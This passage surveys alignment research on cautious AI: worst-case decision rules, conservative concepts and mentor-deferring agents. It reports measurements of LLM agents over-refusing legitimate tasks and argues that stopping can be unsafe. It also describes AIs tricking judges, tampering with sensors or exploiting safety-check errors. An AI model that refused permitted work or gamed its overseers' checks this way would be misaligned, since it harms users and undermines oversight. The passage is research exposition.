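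The result also depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose the designer splits B into 20 versions that differ slightly on which things people value, each with a probability of 0.5%. Together they still have a probability of 10%, but a 1% threshold removes them all. Cohen and Hutter's rule avoids this by counting total probability. With β at 0.95, it would keep A and 11 of the 20 versions.

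*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests a related cut-off, α. The system ranks hypotheses by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, the correct hypothesis stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

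In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, each with a random list of ten yes-or-no features. An action's reward was the number of its features that counted, plus random noise. The agent didn't know which features counted, so it started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended it early. A safety check blocked any action whose chance of an explosion was too high under at least one hypothesis in the set.

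A 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values, considering the worst case had no clear advantage over simply averaging the risk over the posterior. The researchers deliberately made high rewards dangerous to represent tasks where usefulness conflicts with safety, so the trade-off may be milder in other tasks. They list limiting overcaution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm.

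### Conservative concepts

A designer can also make a system cautious by narrowing its concept of what it should produce. The Arbital page *Conservative concept* describes this as learning a simple rule that covers the good examples and accepts as little else as possible.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | New numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5 |
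| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 |

The first rule accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. The last rule accepts nothing beyond the examples, so a system that followed it could only copy them.

The page's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates them might accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the ten examples contained any. The designers could add that burrito as a bad example, but the AI might still accept one poisoned with ricin, and if they added that too, one containing radioactive iodine. A rule drawn closely around the good burritos could exclude all three poisons without a list of them, because the good burritos contain none. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves, since a poisoned one can look safe in a photograph.

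Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem with screwdrivers. An AI whose concept of a screwdriver is too simple might make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper, while one whose concept is too narrow might make none because it can't reproduce any of its examples exactly. Requiring each new screwdriver to be indistinguishable from the examples could also fail, because the AI might notice that the paint is a different shade but not have the right paint to match it.

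Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. For a system with a set of plausible hypotheses, this would mean accepting only objects that every hypothesis classifies as screwdrivers. Conservative concepts would then have the same weakness as other cautious rules, because each additional hypothesis could exclude more screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether there is a natural stopping point between a concept that is too simple and one that is too narrow.

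The Arbital page also proposes conservative planning, which favours familiar methods. To make a burrito, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building it with tiny machines. If only an unusual method would work well, the AI could ask the user to approve the unusual step. Familiar methods can still be harmful. An AI that had to make people smile might give them heroin, because existing drugs are a familiar cause of smiles. The page also warns that a powerful search might find a dangerous object even within a narrow concept.

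### Christiano and Yudkowsky on burritos

In March 2016, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed on Arbital whether conservative concepts need separate research. Christiano (2016) suggested that an AI could keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object.

Suppose the AI has seen fresh burritos labelled good and stale ones labelled bad. Under one hypothesis, which has probability 0.6, any freshness above 5 on some scale is acceptable. Under another, which has probability 0.4, only values from 5 to 9 are acceptable. A burrito with a freshness of 7 is acceptable under both, while one with a freshness of 20 has only a 60% chance of being acceptable. The AI therefore makes an ordinary burrito without needing a separate rule to be conservative.

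Yudkowsky replied that the AI might not consider the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh. Without it, the AI might remove all staleness and then keep trying to make the burrito fresher. The AI might also learn how people classify burritos and make a strange object whose appearance tricks them into being certain it is a burrito. He accepted that considering enough hypotheses might make an AI conservative, but thought that building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far beyond human ability.

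Three days later, Christiano separated two situations. In the first, the designers hope that the AI will extend the concept from its examples to new cases as they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, they have a process that can judge whether something is a burrito, and they only need the AI to avoid mistakes. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI can use that concept to earn a high reward from the judge, so the designers don't need to add it themselves.

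Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with and that could detect poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that a judge only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker would probably be enough, though he wasn't certain. If the judge checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each one as the maker did, and the checks would add only 50% to the total. He called finding a strategy that would let the judge succeed the biggest open problem for his approach.

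Christiano's argument depends on having a reliable judge. If the judge misses a slow poison, the AI can learn to classify poisoned burritos as definitely burritos. If nobody can build a suitable judge, the AI has to generalise from examples, which is the case Christiano considered hopeless.

### When stopping is unsafe

A cautious system that finds no acceptable action falls back on its default, so the default has to be safe. Byrnes argues that an AI paralysed by indecision has failed but isn't dangerous, unless it is in charge of an emergency such as a burning aircraft falling from the sky. Early AIs could be unsuitable for emergencies and still invent technologies or help design safer successors. Developers must know in advance which tasks the AI can safely stop.

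Suppose an aircraft has lost its engines and doing nothing scores −1,000 under every hypothesis. A rule that accepts any improvement on doing nothing would allow the autopilot to land on a crowded road as well as in an empty field, because either is better than crashing. A rule that blocks every action with a substantial risk might block both landings. In the explosion experiment, the episode ended when the safety check blocked every action, but an aircraft would keep descending. Handing control to a pilot helps only if the pilot has enough time to respond.

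A surgical robot can stop safely before the first cut, but stopping afterwards would leave the patient with an open wound. If ten steps remain after the cut, and each has an independent 2% chance of making the robot stop, it has about an 18% chance of stopping midway. The robot needs to account for that chance before it starts, and after the cut its default has to change from "don't start" to something like "close the wound". *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents deciding whether to stop partway through a task must account for uncertainty from earlier steps, actions they can't reverse and the further effects of a mistake.

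*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives language-model agents a "quit" action that ends the task immediately. Quitting can prevent further harmful steps, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. If an agent has deleted an old database before finishing the new copy, quitting leaves the user without a complete database.

Delay can also do harm. Suppose a system can't determine which of two doses a patient needs. The right dose scores 10, the wrong one scores −20, and each hour without medicine subtracts 5 points. If the system uses maximin and looks only one hour ahead, it will choose to wait, because −5 is better than −20. It will make the same choice every hour and never act. If no pharmacist will be available for ten hours, the system should compare −50 for waiting with −20 for the wrong dose.

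### Pressure to lower caution

Even where stopping is safe, developers have little use for a system that always stops. Byrnes expects them to keep lowering the caution setting until the system does useful work, and he doubts that the remaining caution would be enough. A setting that is both useful and safe may not exist. In the explosion experiment, for example, the agent could earn more reward with a higher α, but α had to be very low to guarantee that the set contained the correct hypothesis.

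Developers can see immediately when a system does nothing, but they may not see a rare disaster in testing. If a less cautious version causes one disaster per 1,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test tasks without a disaster.

Recent tests of language-model agents have measured some of the drawbacks of caution. These agents refuse because of their training or the text in their context and don't compare explicit hypotheses, so the tests are only indirect evidence about the alignment proposal. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers put examples of earlier refusals into a model's context and then gave it legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of those tasks that each model wrongly refused.

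| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 refusals | 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The paper reports that the same examples can make agents safer, but both the safety benefit and the share of legitimate tasks refused vary between models. With 20 refusals in context, one Llama model refused about one legitimate task in seven, while the largest Qwen model refused fewer than one in a hundred. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model became much more cautious than several smaller models.

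*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models refused 43.8% of legitimate cybersecurity tasks, and a test with 80,000 prompts that found a high correlation between safety and refusing harmless requests. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only tasks it should refuse. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs tasks on which the agent should act with tasks on which it should hold back, and measures both kinds of error. A month earlier, *Designing for Doubt* had argued that researchers could measure when agents paused too much but had no systematic way to measure when agents went ahead without enough information.

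According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), attackers can also exploit caution, because more cautious agents can be easier to stop with made-up warnings.

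## Systems that ask when unsure and act when the hypotheses agree

Researchers have tried both asking a person and acting cautiously in the game CoinRun, and asking worked better. Several theoretical agents hand decisions to a mentor when they are unsure. These agents have proven limits on how often they ask or how much harm they do, but the proofs rely on strong assumptions, and most of the agents would take too much computation to build.

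### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. In the version from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin is always at the far right of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the test levels, the coin is in a random place.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compared four agents on such test levels. The baseline agent moved or jumped right at random, and often ran into the coin on the way. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Its small advantage over the baseline probably came from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. On one level, it ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

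The other two agents used ACE, which trains hypotheses to differ on unlabelled cases.

1. ACE learned from the training levels which situations earned a reward. It saw each situation as the last two frames of the game plus a bar showing the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 new levels, moving mostly right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information there.
3. ACE produced two reward functions that fit the training levels. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin.
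4. The "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. The fourth agent instead showed a person one high-scoring picture from each reward function, and the person picked the picture that showed the right goal. That answer provided one bit of information.
5. The fourth agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen reward function in place of the game's own reward.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin (%) | Lead over baseline (points) |
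|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50 | |
| Standard | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| Prudent | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| One bit of human feedback | 71.70 | 16.20 |

With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels would change each rate by less than half a percentage point. But the paper gives only one rate for each agent, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The fourth agent, unlike the standard agent, also practised on the new levels. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for going right.

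Even the best agent missed the coin on 28% of levels, and the success rates don't show why. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts failures where the agent dies or gets stuck separately from those where it reaches the end without the coin. Only the second kind suggests that the agent has the wrong goal.

The prudent agent was also less cautious than its name suggests, because it maximised its average score across the hypotheses, not its worst-case score. Suppose it can either run safely to the end without the coin or try for both, with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of dying before it reaches either. Running to the end scores 1 under "go right" and 0 under "get the coin", for an average of 0.5. Trying for both scores 0.4 under each hypothesis. The prudent agent would leave the coin, while a maximin agent would try for both.

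ACE's developers ran this test themselves, and ACE was proprietary at the time. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reproduced the standard agent's failure but did not test ACE. It also found a simpler fix: when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to get the coin wherever it was. However, this fix requires designers to realise beforehand that the coin's position matters, whereas ACE needed only unlabelled frames from the new levels.

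### Why the correct hypothesis usually survives

Success rates on one game are weak evidence of what a system will do elsewhere, so theorists have looked for guarantees. Several of the proofs rely on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the correct hypothesis is unlikely ever to lose nearly all of its probability if it is in the set.

Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses about its user. One is that the user accepts half of its suggestions, and the other is that the user accepts three quarters. The robot gives each a probability of 0.5, and the first is correct. If the user accepts the next suggestion, the probability of the correct hypothesis falls to 0.4. If the user refuses, it rises to 0.667. The inverse of this probability starts at 2 and is equally likely to move to 2.5 or 1.5, so its average is still 2.

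In general, the inverse never rises on average when the correct hypothesis describes how the data arise. This gives

P[ P(h\* | Dₜ) ≥ δ × P(h\*) at every time t ] ≥ 1 − δ

where h\* is the correct hypothesis and Dₜ is the data up to time t. If h\* starts with a probability of 0.01, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls below 0.0005. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* explains this with a share whose price is not expected to rise. If the price had more than a 5% chance of growing twentyfold, investors could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for that.

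A system can therefore drop very improbable hypotheses and still be likely to keep the correct one for its whole lifetime. The data don't have to come from an unchanging source, so the result also applies to a system whose own actions create new situations. The correct hypothesis must have a nonzero probability at the start.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter use this fact in their proof that a pessimistic agent rarely causes an event for the first time. The agent plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models, which together have a probability above β. At each step, it also decides whether to let the mentor act:

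1. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its best plan.
2. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
3. It calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number, Z.
5. It lets the mentor choose the next action if X > Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

Suppose β is 0.9 and four world-models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The agent considers the first three, whose probabilities add up to 0.95. One plan is worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 under these three, and another is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The agent prefers the second plan because its lowest value is higher, so Y is 0.4. If X is 0.7 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

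The agent decides whether to ask based on whether the mentor might do much better, so it may ask even when its world-models agree. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plans eventually become at least as valuable as the mentor's behaviour, and that the probability of asking tends to 0. Roughly, while the mentor seems to do much better, the agent keeps deferring and sees more of the results of the mentor's actions. Its leading world-models come to agree about those actions, so copying the mentor no longer looks risky in the worst case.

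The agent can also do better than the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

The proofs assume that the set of world-models includes the true one, that the set of mentor models includes the mentor's actual policy, and that the true reward never falls below some positive minimum. They put no limit on how long the agent takes to learn, so the result would still hold for an agent that asked at each of its first billion steps. Cohen and Hutter also have no efficient way to run the agent unless its set of world-models is very simple.

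### The imitation learner

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries only to copy its mentor rather than improve on them. The agent needs a set of models of the mentor, but no reward or model of the world. It drops models that are too improbable compared with those ranked above them, using the same cut-off α as *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. It then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives each action.

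Suppose the cleaning robot finds a sheet of paper and has three models of its mentor.

| | Keep | Discard |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The robot keeps the paper with probability 0.7, discards it with probability 0.1, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.2. If all three models had given 0.9 for keeping and 0.1 for discarding, the robot would never ask, and it would discard one sheet in ten, just as the mentor does. The robot therefore asks only when its models differ, however much the mentor's choices vary.

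The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's starting probability. While it is in the set, the robot is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be to take it, so the robot has zero probability of taking on its own an action that the mentor would never take.

The limit on asking is

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

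where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions. The robot may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The formula implies that the expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency with three demanding clients. For each restaurant request, the mentor makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. The learner began with 531,441 models of how the mentor chooses. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

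The theorem's bound is far looser than this result. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in the test, and equal starting probabilities, the right-hand side of the formula is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Another theorem limits how much more likely a bad event becomes when the learner replaces the mentor. It assumes that the environment and the mentor respond in the same way regardless of who chose an action. The limit is very weak even in a simple case. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it is useful only for events that have a probability below about 10^(−21,000) when the mentor is in charge.

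Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts. A driving agent, for example, would get a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues don't need this assumption, but their set of models still has to include the mentor's actual behaviour. Designers also have to choose α without knowing w.

### Learning which actions are traps

A trap is a situation that permanently lowers what an agent can achieve. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns 1 point every round, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. The second world swaps the effects of the two actions. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both, and trying an action to find out may trap it.

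Kosoy's solution is to learn from a "sane" mentor. In every situation, such a mentor avoids all actions that destroy long-term value and has a probability above ε of taking one of the best actions. If the mentor might take an action, it must be safe. Each of the agent's N hypotheses therefore describes both how the world works and what the mentor might do. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give all N hypotheses the same probability.
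2. Every T rounds, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopt the best plan under it.
3. Before each action, check that the mentor might take it in this situation under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. Otherwise let the mentor act.
4. Update the probabilities using the result and, if the mentor acted, the mentor's choice.
5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η. If this removes the hypothesis behind the current plan, take only actions that pass the check until the next draw, and delegate when there are none.

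In the two-world example, neither action passes the check at first, because each is a trap under one hypothesis. The agent lets the mentor act, sees the mentor choose action a, and rules out the second world, so it never needs to ask again.

In general, each delegation provides expected information of at least order ηε. The agent starts with ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε). A higher η means fewer questions but a greater chance of discarding the correct hypothesis.

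The time horizon is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the agent. If the designer chooses η and T to suit the horizon, the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon. The upper limit on the average loss per round, compared with the best possible plan, shrinks at the same rate. A horizon 10,000 times longer means about ten times as many delegations and reduces the limit on loss to about a tenth.

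These rates can be misleading for short horizons. The limit on the loss also grows as N^1.5, so if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, an agent with 100 hypotheses would need a horizon of more than a trillion rounds for the limit to be informative. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and it assumes that one hypothesis is correct about both the world and the mentor. The hypotheses also share one known reward function, so the agent is uncertain about what its actions will do but not about what people want.

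### Asking about unfamiliar cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute in complex environments. In the paper's model, an agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds. A payoff of 0.999 in every round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

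The agent never sees these payoffs, so it can learn only from what the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar cases:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y in case x, m(x) is the mentor's action in case x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two cases. The constant L measures how quickly old advice becomes dangerous as the distance between cases grows.

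This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the range of possible cases into many sections and gives each its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice about one.

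Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses will be wrong. If L is 1 and the cases range from 0 to 1, each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. After about 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

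The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited flexibility. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. In the example above, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. The following algorithm works if the VC dimension has a fixed limit and no small region contains too many of the cases on average. It also works when an opponent chooses the cases, if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, has a fixed limit.

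1. Build a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give them equal weights.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduce the weights of the policies that got the answer wrong.
3. If there was no such question, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. Look for an earlier, similar case in which the mentor took that action. If there is none, ask the mentor and store the answer.
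5. Otherwise, take the action.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. A KWIK learner must avoid wrong answers altogether, but this agent can make mistakes as long as their total risk is small.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe shrinks to 0 as the number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. Both can fall very slowly. If one number describes each case, halving the upper bound on the gap takes about 8 times as many rounds, and halving the bound on the share of questions takes about 64 times as many. With ten numbers per case, the factors are about 2 million and 4 trillion.

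The amount of computation also grows quickly. For 1,000 rounds, one number per case and a VC dimension of 5, the list in step 1 could contain about 10¹⁸ policies, and the algorithm has to go through the whole list repeatedly.

Advice about similar cases also depends on a good measure of similarity. If the cleaning robot compares sheets of paper by size and thickness, a child's drawing may count as almost identical to an advertising leaflet that the mentor threw away. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but the assumption would hold here only if L were enormous, and the guarantee would then be nearly useless.

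The theory compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of cases, even though the agent's actions may affect which cases come later. The gap between them therefore leaves out any harm from the agent reaching more dangerous cases than the mentor would have met. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can also learn to earn a high reward with few questions when its actions have lasting effects and it has only one attempt.

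### Blocking harmful actions without a mentor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* replaces the mentor with a safety check that blocks risky actions. The check's theories about the world also cover what counts as harm.

| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 7.7%. One proposed check takes its estimate from the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, which is C, so the estimate is 90%. A theorem shows that if the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, this estimate will be at least as high as the true risk once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

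The other check uses the cut-off α and allows the source to change. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three theories and again estimates a 90% risk. With α at 0.1, it drops C and estimates a 10% risk. A system that blocks risks above 20% would therefore block the action at the first setting and allow it at the second. If C is correct, allowing the action would very probably cause harm.

In the paper's experiment with exploding machines, the estimated risk at a high α was at least as high as the true risk for most actions, but it was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. An estimate that is cautious for most actions can therefore still understate the risk of dangerous ones.

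The check may also help with tampering. Suppose harm depends on what actually happens under one theory and on what the sensors record under another. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, much like "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans". With a low enough α, the system will probably keep both, and if tampering is harmful under the first theory, the system can avoid the first act of tampering. If the sensors fail, the records will fit the wrong theory better.

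The experiment used only 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to list easily. For larger problems, the researchers suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and to search for a cautious theory. They note that these networks will make errors, and that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit those errors.

### What each agent needs

The table shows how the number of questions grows over a million rounds, with all constants and logarithms set to 1. For Kosoy's agent, the time horizon is a million rounds.

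| Agent | Questions | What the mentor must be like | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter (pessimistic agent) | No rate known | Follows a policy in the agent's set | Only with very simple world-models |
| Cohen and colleagues (imitation learner) | 10,000 | Follows a policy in the agent's set | In principle, and in a toy test |
| Kosoy | 32 | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | For short lists of small worlds |
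| Plaut and colleagues | 100,000 with one number per case, 720,000 with ten | Follows a policy in a known, limited class, with advice that suits similar cases | Only for very limited classes |
| *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* | None | No mentor | In a toy test |

These figures can't be used to rank the agents, because the problems differ and the constants can be enormous. Kosoy's agent needs few questions partly because it starts with a short list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right. Kosoy also sets the most demanding standard of success, comparing the agent with the best possible plan. The pessimistic agent and the one from Plaut and colleagues only have to do about as well as their mentors, which is easy if the mentor is careless.

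All four mentors in the table immediately choose an action when asked. The theorems don't cover a person who is asleep or who chooses badly because the situation is unfamiliar. Kosoy's proof rules out some bad choices by assuming that the mentor never enters a trap, even in situations no person has seen before.

The CoinRun agent asks a person to choose its goal, not its next action. A mentor's action settles what to do in one case, and perhaps in similar ones, whereas the person who picked the picture of the coin settled the goal for all 50,000 test levels. This avoided many questions, but it worked because ACE had already found the correct reward function and could show it in a picture the person understood.

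## When every hypothesis is wrong

A cleaning robot that asks its user questions and acts cautiously can still do harm if none of its hypotheses is correct. Suppose the user wants everything except litter left where it is (hypothesis C), but the robot has considered only A (clear floors) and B (keep valued things). Putting the child's drawing on the table scores 3 under A and 2 under B, while leaving it on the floor scores 0 under both. The robot therefore moves the drawing to the table, whether it uses maximin or the rule that allows only improvements on leaving it. Moving it actually scores −5, so the user ends up 5 points worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

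Asking doesn't prevent this. A and B disagree about discarding the drawing, so the robot asks, "Do you want to keep this?" The user truthfully says yes. The robot rules out A, becomes certain of B and puts the drawing on the table. With one hypothesis left, it has no reason to ask whether the user minds it moving things. Averaging doesn't help either, because every weighted average of A and B gives the table between 2 and 3 points.

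### When agreement is evidence

If at least one of the plausible hypotheses is correct, any verdict they all agree on must be right, because the correct hypothesis agrees with it. If none is correct, they may agree only because they share a mistake, as preference models trained on the same data often do.

A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, suggests a weaker requirement than realizability. For every action that the person's true preferences would veto, at least one hypothesis in the set must veto it too. If the robot had considered the hypothesis that its user thinks it is clumsy and hates it handling anything, it would have left the drawing on the floor, even though that hypothesis is wrong about the reason. Someone still has to include a hypothesis that vetoes moving things, and each added hypothesis that vetoes more actions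 leaves the robot with fewer it can take.

More data may not reveal that the correct hypothesis is missing, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 90% to hypothesis A and 10% to hypothesis B. It moves a toy to the table every day, and the user complains five days in a row. If each complaint has a 1% chance under A and a 2% chance under B, the probability of B rises from 10% to 78%, even though the chance of all five complaints under B is less than one in 300 million. The two probabilities still add up to 100%, so they don't show that both hypotheses fit the data badly.

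A separate test of how well the best hypothesis fits would catch this. Taylor and colleagues write that an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag its predictions as possibly flawed. The robot could flag its predictions after the complaints, but not before it moved anything, because A, B and C all fit its experience with litter perfectly.

Demski adds that without a correct hypothesis, beliefs may never settle. Suppose a user accepts half of a robot's suggestions, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the user accepts a quarter of them or three quarters. Each acceptance triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each refusal divides them by three. After 100 suggestions, ten more acceptances than refusals would be quite ordinary, and would put the odds at 59,049 to 1. A later run of refusals could reverse them. The robot would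 spend most of its time nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis or the other.

### What it costs to drop the assumption

A KWIK learner answers only when its hypotheses agree, so it can't discover a mistake they all share. *Reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes such a learner with 100 experts in place of hypotheses, one of which has to be good. If all 100 make the same mistake, the learner answers without asking and never sees the correct answer.

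Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, study what happens when even the best hypothesis is only approximately right. They show that an efficient "agnostic" learner of this kind can still support an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues warn that the number of labels people must provide may grow exponentially with the number of features, even if every hypothesis is a weighted sum of those features.

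As a rough illustration, suppose a reward is a weighted sum of 20 yes-or-no features. If that is exactly true, a learner can work out the score of every combination by asking 20 questions, one about each feature on its own. But suppose the true score of any case can differ from the weighted sum by up to 0.1. The errors in the 20 answers can add up to 2, and the score of a case with all 20 features can differ by another 0.1, so the prediction for that case may be off by as much as 2.1. A learner that must be accurate to within 0.5 can't give that prediction, and there are more than a million combinations it might have to ask about.

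KWIK learning sometimes needs this many labels even when the set contains a correct hypothesis. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a worst case of 2ⁿ − 1 labels for finding the one n-bit string whose label is "yes". Weighted sums, by contrast, take few labels to learn when one of them is exactly right, but can take very many when none is.

Taylor and colleagues mention that, instead of comparing separate hypotheses, a system could use one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. They think useful guarantees may be possible if this distribution is a mixture that includes a good distribution, which they call a "grain of truth". This still assumes that the designers included a good distribution, and using the mixture would take far too much computation without good approximations.

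### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Designers might try to secure realizability by considering every possible reward function. The set would then include the correct one, but the system would still have to identify it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue from four premises that the system can't do this from people's behaviour.

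1. Behaviour depends on a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever process turns a person's wants into actions, including their mistakes.
2. Every reward function fits every possible behaviour if a suitable planner goes with it.
3. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't rule out absurd ones, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any can be.
4. The combination that people would consider reasonable is more complex than these.

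A learner that relies only on behaviour and simplicity will therefore favour an absurd account of what the person wants. Suppose a tired user leaves a drawing on the floor overnight. All of these accounts fit:

| How the user plans | What the user wants |
|---|---|
| Puts off small jobs when tired | The drawing put away |
| Acts the same way whatever they want | Nothing |
| Always takes the best immediate action | 1 point for whatever they do |
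| Always takes the worst immediate action | −1 point for whatever they do |
| Acts like a tired person who wants the opposite | The drawing left out |

Once their details are filled in, all five hypotheses can predict the same behaviour in every situation. Watching the user for longer doesn't help tell them apart, because the proof assumes the learner can already predict everything the user will do. Asking questions doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour.

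Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding a few lines to any such program makes it compute what the user does in each situation. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the accounts in the middle three rows, so these accounts are at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. Reversing the reasonable account takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward.

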